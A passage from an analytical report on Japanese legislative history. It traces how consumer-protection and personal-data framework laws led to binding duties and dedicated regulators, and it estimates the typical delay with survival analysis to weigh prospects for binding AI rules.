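The next two important laws do not fit the scale, because consumers enforce them in court. Under the Product Liability Act of 1994, a maker must compensate people harmed by a defective product even if the maker was not at fault. *消費者庁関連3法案の策定とその成立過程について* (川口, 2017) reports that the law took 20 years, although the government's advisory council on consumer policy had backed the idea in several reports. The 1968 act had included this council in its framework, so expert preparation under a basic act can go on for decades before a law passes.

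Businesses had worried about the law, but GISPRI (2016), a Japanese policy research institute, judges that their fears proved groundless because manufacturers already exceeded the safety level the law required. Matsumoto (2015), in *現代の消費者政策にみる法律と社会的責任の関係*, sees a larger effect, saying that the law made senior managers take safety seriously and led companies to revise their designs, instructions and warnings. Both could be right if companies made many of these changes while the law was still being debated.

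The Consumer Contract Act of 2000 lets consumers cancel some contracts and makes some unfair terms void. Its general duty to inform customers has no legal effect of its own. Since a 2006 amendment, certified consumer groups have been able to ask a court to stop a business from breaking the act, which Matsumoto calls a kind of privatised regulation. A 2013 law also lets specially certified groups recover money for many consumers at once, but it excludes compensation for injuries, including those caused by dangerous products.

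### What the 2004 rewrite changed

In May 2004 the Diet amended the 1968 act for the first time and renamed it the Consumer Basic Act (now titled *Basic Act on Consumer Policies* in the government's English translation). Legislators removed "protection" from the title because they wanted the law to treat consumers as people with rights who could look after their own interests. Article 2 lists those rights, which include safety, free choice, information, education, a say in policy and prompt redress.

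The rewrite gave consumers no new rights they could enforce. Article 2 requires consumer policy to respect their rights, but it does not say that a person can sue a company or the state for violating them. The new provisions for businesses were just as weak. For instance, companies should try to draw up their own codes of conduct. Consumers, likewise, should try to inform themselves. The government, however, had to adopt a consumer plan, which the cabinet approved in April 2005.

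The rewritten act's main effects were indirect. During the debate, the legislator Haraguchi argued that stating the rights would guide the drafting of individual laws. Matsumoto soon tried to use the act this way. In a foreword for JARO, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, he called its clause on consumer groups a foothold for giving them the right to sue. The Diet gave them that right two years later. The 2009 law that created the Consumer Affairs Agency also bases the agency's mission on Article 2 of the act. Later reformers could build on the rewritten act, but it is much harder to show that they would have failed without it.

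### Accident reports after Paloma

Before 2006, companies did not have to tell the government about serious accidents involving their household products. That year the public learned that people had died of carbon monoxide poisoning from Paloma gas water heaters and that office shredders had cut off small children's fingers. The Diet amended the Consumer Product Safety Act before the end of the year.

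Makers and importers must now report a serious accident within ten days of learning of it. The authorities publish the report quickly, and METI has a government testing institute look for the cause. The findings can lead to public warnings or orders. Retailers that hear of an accident should inform the maker or importer. METI's 2025 outline of the product safety laws says the government introduced the system because of lessons from the past.

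This is the clearest support for the shock view in consumer law. Japan had required companies to meet safety standards for 33 years before it required them to report when their products seriously hurt someone. Without such reports, officials could check a product before sale but might not notice a pattern of deaths afterwards. As of 2015, according to Matsumoto, the reporting duty did not apply to companies that made or imported food.

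### A regulator, once a prime minister wanted one

Calls for a consumer agency began decades before the government created one. The Housewives' Association, a national consumer group, said it had wanted one since 1948. Its president, Oku, who sat in the upper house, proposed a ministry for daily life in 1959. In 1962 she told the prime minister that each ministry favoured the industry it supervised. The government created a consumer bureau in its economic planning agency in 1965, but 川口 finds no sign that officials seriously considered anything stronger until Yasuo Fukuda became prime minister in September 2007.

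Fukuda promised a new body with strong powers in a speech on 18 January 2008. He mentioned false labels in the speech, and a run of food labelling scandals in 2007 explains the promise better than the frozen dumplings from China that inspectors found to contain a pesticide that month. The Japan Times' *Consumer bill on back burner* (2009) presents the agency as a response to the dumplings, but 川口, who worked on the reform in the Cabinet Office, shows that the news about them broke on 30 January, after the speech. The dumplings probably made the plan seem more urgent. Handling the case also gave the minister in charge of the plan practice in coordinating several ministries during an emergency.

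Most of the government wanted the new body to advise other ministries but not to issue orders to companies. Some ministers argued that the ministries in charge of each industry could protect consumers better because they knew the companies best. Fukuda decided in April 2008 that the agency would also enforce laws of its own. The cabinet's plan for the agency, *消費者行政推進基本計画* (2008), was unusually plain about the conflict of interest, describing consumer protection since the nineteenth century as only an indirect result of promoting industry.

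Fukuda resigned in September 2008, but his successor, Taro Aso, kept the bills a priority. The opposition controlled the upper house and wanted a more independent body whose head the Diet would approve. After 58 hours of committee debate in the lower house, the parties settled on the agency plus a separate Consumer Commission that could make recommendations to the prime minister. The Diet passed the three bills unanimously on 29 May 2009, and the agency opened on 1 September.

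One of the three was the Consumer Safety Act, which gave the agency powers in four main areas:

- Ministries, local governments and the National Consumer Affairs Center must tell it immediately about serious accidents.
- It can ask another ministry to use that ministry's own powers against a danger.
- If no existing law covers the danger, it can order a company to act, even if the company has broken no law.
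- In such "gap" cases it can also ban the sale of a product for up to six months, as Matsumoto explained when the agency opened.

川口 knew of no precedent in other fields of Japanese law for the power to fill gaps between existing laws. This power addresses a common weakness of regulation by sector, which is that a new product may not fall under any ministry. In 2012 the Diet expanded the power to order companies to act so that it also covered serious financial losses affecting many consumers. It also created a commission to investigate the causes of accidents.

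The agency meets the definition of a dedicated regulator, since consumer protection is its main task and it can give orders to companies. It took over all or part of about 30 laws, mostly on labelling and sales practices, along with the accident reports. But the ministries kept most safety regulation, so METI still writes the standards for household products while promoting the industries that make them.

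The regulator took four decades, although the Diet needed only 16 months after Fukuda's speech. Ministries stood to lose powers and had little reason to propose the change themselves. It probably took a prime minister to overrule them, and none before Fukuda had made it a priority. Business opposition does not explain the delay well, because 川口 reports that business groups raised no objections to the bills, unlike the laws on product liability and contracts. The bills mostly rearranged the government and imposed few new duties on companies.

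### Reaching sellers abroad

Until recently, the product safety laws relied on a maker or importer in Japan whom officials could inspect. Online marketplaces weakened this system because foreign companies could sell to Japanese customers without an importer. In June 2024 the Diet amended the Consumer Product Safety Act and the laws on electrical goods, gas appliances and liquefied petroleum gas to deal with this, as METI's product safety division explains. The changes took effect on 25 December 2025.

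A foreign company that sells regulated products directly to consumers in Japan now has the same basic duties as an importer. It must also appoint a "domestic administrator", a person or company with an address in Japan. According to METI's outline, the administrator must be able to speak Japanese, have authority to receive official orders on the seller's behalf, keep copies of the test records, and accept inspections. If it fails in these duties, it can face penalties and the seller can lose the right to use the safety mark. An administrator that wants to end the contract must tell METI at least 30 days in advance, so that the seller is not suddenly left without a representative.

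METI can also ask an online marketplace to remove a dangerous product if the seller seems unlikely to recall it. This includes foreign marketplaces that serve Japanese consumers, which METI judges from signs such as prices in yen and delivery to Japan. The ministry can publish the names of sellers that break the law. Publicity may deter a company with no assets in Japan more than fines would, although it is less of a deterrent to a seller that can easily change its name.

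The same amendment created safety rules for children's products. Toys for children under three now need a special mark and warnings, according to 九州経済産業局's *改正製品安全４法が令和７年12月25日に施行されます* (2025), a notice from METI's regional office in Kyushu. Previously, the government could generally act against an unsafe toy only after an accident. METI's main reasons for the reform were the growth of online trade and the lack of rules that applied before sale, not a single disaster.

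The domestic administrator gives officials someone in Japan to inspect and punish when the seller is overseas, though it does not guarantee that the seller will obey. The difficulty of enforcing rules overseas also worried the drafters of the 2016 space law and would arise under the draft AI amendment.

### Did the 1968 act lead to the law of 1973?

The Consumer Product Safety Act came just over five years after the basic act, and the law creating the agency came 41 years after it. The five-year gap is shorter if all consumer protection counts, not only product safety, because a 1971 amendment required estate agents to safeguard buyers' advance payments, according to an official chronology reproduced by 京都市 (Kyoto City).

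The five-year gap is weak evidence that the basic act led to the general safety law, since Japan was already passing product laws without one. A machinery research institute's list of safety laws includes ones on gas (1954), electrical appliances (1961) and liquefied petroleum gas (1967). In 1960 the public learned that canned "beef" often contained whale or horse meat, and two labelling laws followed in 1962. The pressure continued after 1968. A scandal over defective cars broke in 1969, and in 1970 the health ministry published its first national survey of SMON, a nerve disease later traced to a common stomach medicine. The government might well have passed a general safety law in response to such events even without the basic act.

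The best evidence for the basic act's influence comes from smaller measures. In March 1969, ten months after the act passed, the Diet made consumer protection a task of local government, as the resolution had asked. In 1970 the government decided to put a consumer centre in every prefecture, which the resolution had also requested. Both measures match the resolution closely and came soon after the act, so the 1968 legislation very likely helped to produce them.

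The link to the 1973 law is weaker. That law's form fits what the subcommittee wanted, because it covered household goods in general and made consumers' safety its purpose, unlike the older laws for particular industries. But the resolution set no deadline for new laws, and five years is a long time for a direct response, given that the air pollution law of 1968 took less than one. Most likely, the basic act and the 1973 law were both responses to the same public anger about unsafe and mislabelled goods, and the debates of 1968 helped persuade officials to write one general law instead of another for a single industry.

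## Personal data in Japan: early duties, late enforcement

Japanese law on personal data developed in the same order as consumer law, but faster. The Diet imposed enforceable duties on companies about two and a half years after the framework law, and it voted to create a dedicated regulator about 12 years later. Officials were much slower to use their strongest powers, issuing their first emergency order in May 2025, two decades after the duties took effect.

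### A promotion law for the internet

The framework law was the Basic Act on the Formation of an Advanced Information and Telecommunications Network Society, or IT Basic Act, which the Diet passed on 29 November 2000. It aimed to give Japan world-class networks and spread their use. The act set up a strategic headquarters under the prime minister and required a national plan, but gave companies no enforceable duties. Article 22 called for measures to protect personal information so that people could use the networks with confidence. The article set a policy goal without creating enforceable rights, and it did not specify a data protection law.

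Work on such a law had already begun. In 1999 the Diet approved a network linking the resident registers of Japan's municipalities. To win support for the network, the government promised a data law covering private companies. An expert committee published an outline of the law in October 2000, several weeks before the IT Basic Act passed. *個人情報保護法施行後1年間の実態と今後の検討課題* (松野, 2006) traces the data law to domestic and international causes. Abroad, a 1995 EU directive restricted exports of personal data to countries without adequate protection.

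The government's first bill, in 2001, contained principles that applied to everyone who handled personal information. The principles carried no penalties, but newspapers and broadcasters feared that they would hamper reporting. The government withdrew the bill and introduced a new one without the principles. The Diet passed the new bill on 23 May 2003 as the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI).

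### Two kinds of law in one statute

The APPI combined a basic act with an individual act. Its first three chapters, which took effect in May 2003, served as the basic act for the public and private sectors. They set out a general principle and the responsibilities of national and local government, and required the cabinet to adopt a basic policy.

The fourth chapter applied to businesses from 1 April 2005. A company had to say what it would use personal data for, keep the data secure, and supervise its staff and contractors. It generally needed a person's consent before passing the data to someone else. Companies that held data on 5,000 people or fewer were exempt.

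These are safety duties, level 3 on the scale, but the penalties were indirect. The minister for each industry could demand a report, give advice, and then recommend that a company stop a violation. If the company ignored the recommendation without good reason and serious harm was imminent, the minister could issue an order. Disobeying the order was a crime, punishable by up to six months in prison or a fine of up to ¥300,000. In urgent cases the minister could skip the recommendation, but not the order. A company that stopped when ordered paid no fine and kept whatever it had earned from the violation.

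### Eight recommendations in ten years

Ministries seldom went beyond demanding reports. The Consumer Affairs Agency (消費者庁)'s enforcement report, *平成26年度個人情報の保護に関する法律施行状況の概要* (2015), lists 320 demands for reports, two pieces of advice, eight recommendations and no orders between April 2005 and March 2015. Demands for reports fell from 87 in the first year to three in the last.

Over the same decade, companies disclosed about 6,200 leaks and losses of personal data. Most were small, and the yearly number fell from 1,556 to 338, so some decline in enforcement was reasonable. The enforcement counts also leave out informal guidance, which Japanese ministries often prefer. But disclosure was only recommended, so officials could not know how many leaks they had missed.

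The law changed behaviour even without orders. Some organisations became so cautious that they withheld information the law allowed them to share. In 2006 松野 observed that ordinary membership lists were disappearing while leaks continued. In 2015 the government was still urging schools and the police to exchange information about children at risk. Weak enforcement apparently allowed both excessive caution and carelessness to persist.

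The system was also fragmented. By March 2015, ministries had issued 38 guidelines for 27 sectors. No ministry had data protection as its main task.

### The Benesse leak and a single regulator

In July 2014 the education company Benesse revealed a leak of customer data that affected about 29 million customers, many of them children. An engineer working for a contractor had copied the data and sold it to list brokers. METI recommended that the company improve its security and its supervision of contractors. This was the only recommendation any ministry made that year. Ministries also sent industry associations and other bodies 3,263 written requests to make sure that their members followed the law. Prosecutors had to charge the engineer under a trade secrets law because the APPI had no offence for selling stolen data.

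Before Benesse announced the leak, the government had already settled most of the content of the amendment that the Diet passed on 3 September 2015. On 24 June 2014, two weeks before the announcement, the headquarters created by the IT Basic Act adopted an outline that included an independent regulator. Companies wanted clearer rules on using large collections of data, especially after JR East, a railway company, drew complaints in 2013 for selling travel-card records.

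The Diet added two provisions in response to the Benesse leak. One required companies to keep records when they passed data on, so that investigators could trace it. The other made it a crime to steal a customer database or supply it to others for dishonest gain, punishable by up to a year in prison or a ¥500,000 fine. This was the first penalty in the act that could be imposed for misusing data without an earlier order.

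After another leak, at the Japan Pension Service in May 2015, the upper house delayed its debate on the amendment because the same bill extended the use of national identity numbers.

The Personal Information Protection Commission opened in January 2016 and took over the ministries' powers in May 2017. It grew out of a smaller body that had supervised identity numbers since 2014. The government needs the consent of both houses of the Diet to appoint its members, who exercise their powers independently. The commission is a dedicated regulator, but its purpose under the act also includes regard for the usefulness of data to new industries, according to 個人情報保護委員会's *2026年度行政事業レビューシート* (2026), a budget review sheet. The amendment also ended the exemption for small holders of data and required a review every three years. Since April 2023, the national rules have also covered local governments.

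### The European decision and the amendment of 2020

On 23 January 2019 the European Commission decided that Japan protected personal data adequately. Companies could then send data from the EU to Japan without special contracts or other safeguards, and Japan recognised the EU's protection in return. Under European law, an independent supervisor is an important part of adequate protection, and Japan had none for private companies until 2016.

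Japan also had to adopt binding supplementary rules for data from Europe. For example, the APPI gave people no right to see or correct data that a company would delete within six months, but the supplementary rules removed this exception for European data. For a time, a Japanese company's European customers therefore had stronger rights than its Japanese customers. The next amendment, which the Diet passed on 5 June 2020, removed the exception for everyone.

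That amendment made companies report serious leaks to the commission and notify the people affected. The duty covers leaks that involve sensitive data, could cause financial loss, are suspected to be malicious, or affect more than 1,000 people. It took effect in April 2022, 17 years after the duty to keep data secure began.

The maximum fine for a company that disobeyed an order rose from ¥300,000 to ¥100 million. The same maximum applied if the company's staff committed the database offence. But for most violations, including poor security, the penalty was still indirect, as it would be under the draft AI amendment.

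The new reports gave the commission far more information than the ministries had. In the year to March 2026 it handled 17,139 reports from the private sector, according to *個人情報保護委員会「令和７年度年次報告」のご報告* by the lawyers Watanabe and Koshida (2026). About 94 per cent concerned 1,000 people or fewer. Many cases involved hospitals and pharmacies giving documents to the wrong person (*Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025*). The commission carried out 148 inspections and gave guidance or advice to businesses 455 times, but made only two recommendations and issued one order.

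On 16 May 2025, the commission issued its first emergency order, against a list broker that had supplied names and addresses while aware that the buyers might be criminals. The commission usually names a company when it makes a recommendation, and sometimes when it only gives guidance, so publicity partly serves as a penalty, though it should deter a bank more than an obscure list broker.

In a 2026 BUSINESS LAWYERS interview, *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正*, the administrative law scholar Katsuya Uga blames the lack of orders on the wording of the act, which he says made the conditions for an order too strict. Police and prosecutors also have little time for regulatory offences, and the commission's roughly 240 staff can't catch every violation. These problems would remain even if the maximum fine were much higher.

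### What the Diet changed in July 2026

The latest amendment loosened the consent rules and strengthened enforcement. The Diet passed it on 10 July 2026 with votes from the ruling coalition and two opposition parties, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026). Watanabe (2026) gives the fullest account in *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告*, a newsletter from the law firm Miyake.

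Its most important change for AI is an exception for "statistics creation", which means analysing large amounts of data to find general patterns that do not concern any individual. The exception covers AI development that fits this definition. Training a general model on a large dataset may qualify, but scoring individual job applicants normally does not, even if the company calls it statistics.

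A company that relies on the exception can collect sensitive information without consent if it is already public, such as a medical history in a newspaper interview. It can also receive personal data from another organisation without consent, even if the data is sensitive and unpublished. The government confirmed in the Diet that this could include medical histories with names attached. The supplier does not always have to remove the names first, but it would break the law if it carelessly handed over names that the recipient plainly did not need and that were easy to delete. The upper house committee voted down an opposition proposal to exclude sensitive data.

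The safeguards replace consent with public disclosure and limits on use. Both organisations must publish their names and the purpose of the work, and record in writing that they are relying on the exception. The recipient may use the data only for that purpose and may not supply it to anyone else under the exception. *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data without consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the commission's draft rules of 1 October would put the details on a public page that search engines can read. A patient could then find out that a hospital had shared data with an AI company, but only by looking for the notice.

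The amendment also made several smaller changes:

| Subject | Direction | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing that a person clearly expects | Eased | No consent needed, for example when a booking site sends a guest's details to a hotel |
| Notifying people of a leak | Eased | Companies may use another measure if the risk to people's rights is low |
| Children under 16 | Tightened | Consent and notices generally go through a parent or other legal representative; it becomes easier to make a company stop using a child's data |
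| Facial recognition data | Tightened | Companies must disclose its use, and may not supply it to others on an opt-out basis |
| Contractors | Tightened | They may not use a client's data beyond the contracted work, for example to train their own AI models |
| Suppliers of data on an opt-out basis | Tightened | They must check who the recipient is and what the data is for |

The main new sanction is a surcharge that the commission can impose without first issuing an order. PwC Legal Japan's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) lists five conditions:

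- The violation is of a listed kind, such as supplying data without the necessary consent or misusing data obtained under the statistics exception.
- The company received money or another benefit for committing the violation or for stopping it.
- It failed to take reasonable care to prevent the violation.
- The harm to people's rights is significant.
- More than 1,000 people are affected.

The surcharge equals the benefit the company received. A company that sold data illegally for ¥50 million would pay ¥50 million. Repeat offenders would pay more, and companies that report themselves would pay less. If the commission catches only half of such sales, a company could still expect to profit, unless its losses from bad publicity or a criminal case exceeded that profit.

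Poor security is not on the list of violations covered by the new surcharge system. Uga points out that a company that saved money by neglecting security and then lost its customers' data would pay no surcharge. Another leak like Benesse's would therefore not lead to a surcharge unless the company had also been paid for a listed violation.

The Diet also made orders easier to issue. The commission will no longer have to wait until serious harm is imminent before issuing an order, unless it skips the recommendation. It will be able to order a company to notify the people affected, and to ask hosting and cloud companies to help stop a violation. The maximum penalty for the database offence will double to two years in prison or a ¥1 million fine. It will also become a crime to obtain personal information by deception, threats or similar means, for gain or to cause harm.

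Most of this is not yet in force. Some penalty provisions apply from 17 January 2027. The rest, including the AI exception and the surcharge, will start on a date that the cabinet must set no later than 16 July 2028. The surcharge will not apply to conduct before that date. The commission's draft rules gave no start date, so in December 2026 an AI developer in Japan still needed consent in the cases the exception will cover.

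### A data law without duties for companies

Members of the Diet proposed the Basic Act on the Advancement of Public and Private Sector Data Utilization, which passed in December 2016, a year after the APPI's first major amendment. It required national and prefectural plans for the wider use of data and was one of the first Japanese statutes to define AI technology. Unlike the APPI, it had no penalties or enforceable duties for companies.

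Its main legislative result was a 2019 law on digital administration, which required national government bodies to put most of their procedures online. That duty binds the state, so it does not count on the scale. In June 2025 the cabinet called for a fundamental revision of the 2016 act, or a new law. In a lecture published by the data organisation JIPDEC (2026), the lawyer Itakura expected the government to amend the digital administration law instead. The Diet did so on the same day it amended the APPI. The Cabinet Secretariat's outline of that amendment describes a certification scheme for businesses that want to use data held by the state. A company needs the certificate only to obtain such data through the scheme, so it is not a licence in the sense of level 4.

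After almost ten years, the 2016 act had produced no general safety duty for private companies. The act did not necessarily block one, since the APPI already dealt with the most obvious danger and legislators who wanted stricter rules could amend that law. The case shows that a framework law can produce plans and further legislation for years without moving its field up the scale.

### How much leaks, Europe and the framework law explain

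The IT Basic Act contributed little to the first duties. The expert committee had outlined them before the act passed, working under an earlier headquarters that the cabinet had created without a statute. The act's own headquarters had more influence in 2014, when it drew up most of the amendment that created the commission. But the earlier headquarters had done similar work, so the government could probably have managed without a statutory one.

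Foreign rules better explain why Japan created the regulator. Ministries stood to lose powers to it, and the EU gave the government a commercial reason to overrule them. The EU's adequacy decision also led to stronger rights, first for data from Europe and then for everyone's data. The EU had much less influence on penalties. Its own law allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but it accepted Japan's protection as adequate even though Japan had no comparable fines. Japan therefore faced little European pressure to strengthen its penalties, and business opposition had more effect.

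That opposition narrowed the surcharge and, in Uga's view, defeated a plan to let consumer groups sue over data misuse. The Personal Information Protection Commission had studied both ideas in 2024, according to its *Summary of the FY2024 Annual Report* (2025). Companies feared many lawsuits, but Uga notes that consumer groups bring only about five injunction cases a year under existing law.

Leaks and scandals mostly affected the details of reforms, and neither the Benesse leak nor the Rikunabi scandal started the reform that followed it. The Benesse leak led to the rules on tracing data and the database offence. In the 2019 Rikunabi scandal, a job site sold employers predictions of which students would turn down job offers, and the 2020 amendment restricted the transfers of browsing data that had made this possible.

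From 2015, review clauses mainly determined when the law was amended. The 2020 amendment passed almost exactly three years after the 2015 one had fully taken effect. The next passed four years and three months after the 2020 amendment had fully taken effect, following a long dispute over penalties. As in space law, the clauses brought a binding statute back to the Diet without a disaster to prompt it. They did not guarantee stricter rules, since the review that led to the latest amendment also produced the exception for AI.

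Promotion policy helped to shape that exception. The commission's reform policy, *個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しの制度改正方針* (2026), quotes the national AI plan of December 2025, which the AI law requires. The plan called for an early bill to make consent rules easier for AI developers and compliance more effective. It probably made the bill a higher priority for the cabinet, but it did not start the reform, because the commission had begun its review in November 2023, before Japan had an AI law. Companies in this field already had binding duties and wanted some of them relaxed.

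## How often binding rules followed, and how long they took

Japan introduced binding duties in all six fields examined so far: nuclear power, pollution, consumer protection, personal data, space and cybersecurity. But these six can't show how often binding rules follow a framework law, because of selection bias. People remember the Basic Space Act partly because a licensing law followed it, and hardly anyone writes the history of a basic act that led to nothing. A success rate calculated from well-known successes will be close to 100 per cent, whatever the real rate is.

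A fair estimate has to start from a list that someone drew up without regard to what happened later.

### Complete lists of basic acts

The table of basic acts from MLIT, the transport ministry, comes close to this. It lists all 38 that were in force when the ministry compiled it, the latest from December 2009. Only one, the disaster act of 1961, has penalties. Of the 38 acts, 23 were promulgated from 2000 to 2009. Promulgation usually falls within days of the Diet's vote.

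A list of laws in force omits those the Diet has repealed, so a complete count has to add them back. For example, the 1967 pollution act produced the fastest binding rules of the six, but it appears in the table only in a remark because the Basic Environment Act replaced it in 1993.

Miyazaki counted 49 basic acts up to the end of 2015. The total is 51 with the original education and agriculture acts, which the Diet later rewrote completely. The Diet passed at least seven more after 2015, starting with the data act of 2016. HGPI's *What Do Basic Acts Lead To?* (2020), a column from a Japanese health policy institute, lists two health laws from 2018, one on gambling addiction and one on stroke and heart disease. A law on investigating causes of death followed in 2019 and one on the digital society in 2021. The two most recent, on children and dementia, took effect in April 2023 and January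 2024, according to Ujitawara Town's *アンケート問45でお聞きする法律について*, a guide to a local survey. Adding these seven to the 49 and subtracting the IT Basic Act, which the digital society act replaced, gives about 55.

South Korea had 43 basic acts in 2006, according to Park. It had passed 22 of them between 1966 and 1999, and the other 21 in little more than six years. The total has grown since then and now includes the country's AI law.

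These counts leave out promotion laws with much the same structure. With those included, Miyazaki counted 118 Japanese laws by mid-2016. Penalties are more common in promotion laws, but they often serve to supervise organisations that the law creates or designates, such as a fine for refusing an inspection. A column listing penalties therefore isn't enough to identify the laws that regulate safety.

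### What followed each act

The table below leaves out most basic acts, since nobody would expect a licensing law to follow an act on tourism or gender equality. It includes those that deal with technology or with protecting people from accidents, contamination or attack, but omits some borderline subjects, such as the oceans, biomass and national resilience. It treats the digital society act as a continuation of the IT Basic Act. Each delay is counted from the framework law to the first new binding duty, or to December 2026 if none had followed by then.

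| Framework law | Binding rules for private parties | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy (1955) | Followed: reactor licensing, 1957 | 1.5 |
| Disaster countermeasures (1961) | In the act itself | 0 |
| Pollution control (1967) | Followed: air pollution law, 1968, after weaker laws of 1958 and 1962 | 0.8 |
| Consumer protection (1968) | Followed: general product safety law, 1973, after laws on particular goods | 5 |
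| Traffic safety (1970) | Came first: Road Traffic Act, 1960 | Not counted |
| Environment (1993) | Followed: Environmental Impact Assessment Act, 1997, after the pollution laws | 3.6 |
| Science and technology (1995) | None for the field as a whole | 31 so far |
| Manufacturing technology (1999) | None | 28 so far |
| IT (2000) | Followed: personal data law, 2003 | 2.5 |
| Food safety (2003) | Came first: Food Sanitation Act, 1947 | Not counted |
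| Geospatial information (2007) | None | 19.5 so far |
| Space (2008) | Followed: licensing laws, 2016 | 8.5 |
| Cybersecurity (2014) | Followed: equipment screening, 2022; incident reports, 2025 | 7.5 or 10.5 |
| Public and private data (2016) | None | 10 so far |

Binding rules followed the framework law in seven of the 14 fields. They were part of that law in one field and came before it in two, and four fields still have none. Without the three fields whose main rules came with or before the framework law, the rate is seven out of 11, or 64 per cent, far below the six out of six in the famous cases.

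The environment act is the only success not among the earlier cases. The book *Policy Analysis in Japan* uses it as an example of a general law, and the assessment act as an example of a specific one. Under the assessment act, developers of large projects, such as dams and power stations, must study the environmental effects, and the authorities can consider the results when deciding whether to grant a permit.

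In traffic and food safety, the Diet passed the main statute long before the basic act and has amended that statute many times since, so choosing one amendment as the "first" new duty would be arbitrary. The basic acts may still have mattered in these fields. HGPI cites the legal scholar Kawasaki's argument that a basic act also guides changes to existing laws. The disaster act is a stronger example, because the government proposed it after the Isewan typhoon of 1959 to bring together disaster laws that had developed separately.

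### The fields without a successor

The lack of binding successors in four fields doesn't show that legislators neglected serious dangers. The manufacturing act supports industrial skills and research, and general workplace safety law already applied to factories. The geospatial act promotes the use of digital maps and satellite positioning. The main risks of such data are to privacy and national security, which the laws on personal data and satellite images partly cover. The personal data law also applied to the field of the 2016 data act.

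Science and technology is the hardest case to classify. In 2000, five years after the basic act, the Diet banned human cloning, with a maximum penalty of ten years in prison. The ban is binding and regulates a technology, but it covers only a few techniques in one branch of biology. The cloning of Dolly the sheep in Scotland also explains the ban better than the basic act does, since that act is a general law on research funding. The table therefore lists the field as having no successor, although counting the ban as one would be defensible.

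This case matters for AI because the two laws are related. The Cabinet Office's reference texts for the AI bill list provisions from the science and technology act first, then the digital society act. Going by those two acts, the AI law looks more likely to produce plans and budgets than safety duties. But its subject has more in common with cybersecurity, because misuse of AI can cause specific and serious harm.

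A clause requiring the government to take legislative measures is a poor predictor of whether binding rules will follow. MEXT compared the 20 basic acts in force around 2002 and found such a clause in 17. The science and manufacturing acts both had one, but neither led to binding rules for its field. The atomic energy act had none, yet reactor licensing followed quickly. Because the clause is so common, its presence in the AI law is weak evidence of what will follow.

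### The delays in the completed cases

The median of the six original delays is 3.75 years, midway between the two middle values of 2.5 years for personal data and 5 years for consumer protection. The average is higher, at 4.8 years, because the two longest delays raise it.

If the 2022 equipment screening counts as the first binding rule on cybersecurity, the delay for cybersecurity falls from 10.5 years to 7.5. The average falls to 4.3 years, but the median stays at 3.75 because cybersecurity is still in the slower half. Adding the environment act as a seventh case, with a delay of 3.6 years, lowers the median to 3.6.

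The median time to binding rules, 3.75 years, is a poor guide to how long any particular field will take, because pollution took less than one year and cybersecurity perhaps more than ten.

Counting to the day when companies had to comply would lengthen the waits, for personal data from 2.5 years to about 4.3.

### Counting waits that have not ended

All these medians exclude laws that have no binding successor. This makes binding rules look quicker to arrive than they are, because the slowest fields are the most likely to be excluded. The geospatial act's delay is unknown because the Diet could still pass a binding law. If it does, the delay will be at least 19.5 years.

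Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They count each of those patients as a survivor for as long as the trial followed them, rather than discarding them or treating them as having died on the last day. This is called survival analysis, and its most common version is the Kaplan–Meier method. Here, "survival" means that a field still has no new binding duty.

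The median wait for a binding law is 8.5 years, counting all 11 fields, the seven that have got one and the four that have not. Pollution got its binding law after 0.8 years and nuclear power after 1.5 years. Space was the sixth field to get binding rules, when the Diet passed the space laws after 8.5 years, and that was the first point at which more than half of the fields had them.

Only ten years have passed since the 2016 data act, so the method counts it as a field without binding rules up to that point and then drops it from the calculation, rather than treating it as a permanent failure. Cybersecurity was one of four fields still under observation when it got its reporting duty after 10.5 years. The estimated share without binding rules therefore fell by a quarter, from 45 per cent to 34 per cent. It has stayed there because no field on the list took longer than that to get its first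 new duty.

The median depends heavily on which fields belong in the sample:

| Fields included | Number | Median wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| The six original fields, with cybersecurity at 10.5 | 6 | 3.75 |
| The same, with cybersecurity at 7.5 | 6 | 3.75 |
| With the environment act added | 7 | 3.6 |
| With the four unfinished waits added, and cybersecurity at 10.5 | 11 | 8.5 |
| The same 11, with cybersecurity at 7.5 | 11 | 7.5 |
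| The same 11, with the cloning ban counted as a successor | 11 | 5.1 |
| Without the manufacturing and geospatial acts | 9 | 5 |

The choice of date for cybersecurity does not change the median wait among the six cases where binding rules followed, but it shifts the median by a year when cases still without binding rules are included. Reclassifying the cloning ban alone has a larger effect, cutting the median from 8.5 years to about five.

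The last row reflects a more basic doubt about survival analysis, which assumes that fields still without binding rules have roughly the same prospects as the others had at that stage. This is hard to believe of manufacturing skills, for which nobody is drafting a safety law because nobody thinks one is needed. A fairer comparison might include only fields with a serious danger that older laws did not cover. But such dangers are easiest to recognise after a legislature has acted on them, so this restriction would bring back some of the selection bias.

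### The longer wait for a regulator

Leaving out the unfinished waits distorts the result even more for dedicated regulators. In the four original fields that have such a regulator, the wait was just under four years for pollution, almost 15 for personal data, 41 for consumer protection and 56.5 for nuclear power, with a median of about 28 years.

Space and cybersecurity still have no dedicated regulator after 18.5 and 12 years, respectively. Including these unfinished waits raises the median wait for a regulator to 41 years. That figure is a weak forecast because it rests on only four completed cases, but the gap between the wait for a regulator and the wait for the first binding duties is too large to be explained by how the waits were counted. In nuclear power, consumer protection and personal data, the Diet created a regulator at least 12 years after it imposed the first duties.

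### What so few cases can support

The rate of seven out of 11 is very uncertain. If the fields were a random sample, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 31 to 89 per cent. The real uncertainty is larger, because the fields were not chosen at random and another reader of the same lists could reasonably have chosen different ones.

Each field also counts as one case, although some fields' rules cover far more companies than others. The cases are not fully independent, because the pollution and consumer acts passed within a year of each other, when voters were angry about the side effects of rapid growth, and the IT and data acts dealt with overlapping subjects.

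Despite these problems, the record supports some modest conclusions. Binding rules often follow a framework law, but a substantial minority of the laws on the list have gone a decade or more without any. The typical wait is probably longer than in the famous cases. There is no standard interval between a framework law and binding rules, so the record can't be used to predict when binding rules for AI will come.

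Binding duties also seem most likely to come early. Five of the 11 fields had a new one within about five years, and only two of the other six, space and cybersecurity, have gained one since. The fields with the most obvious dangers were probably regulated first, so this pattern doesn't show that waiting itself makes regulation less likely. But supporters of the preparation view can't assume that long preparation will end in a law.

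### Whether the delays have grown

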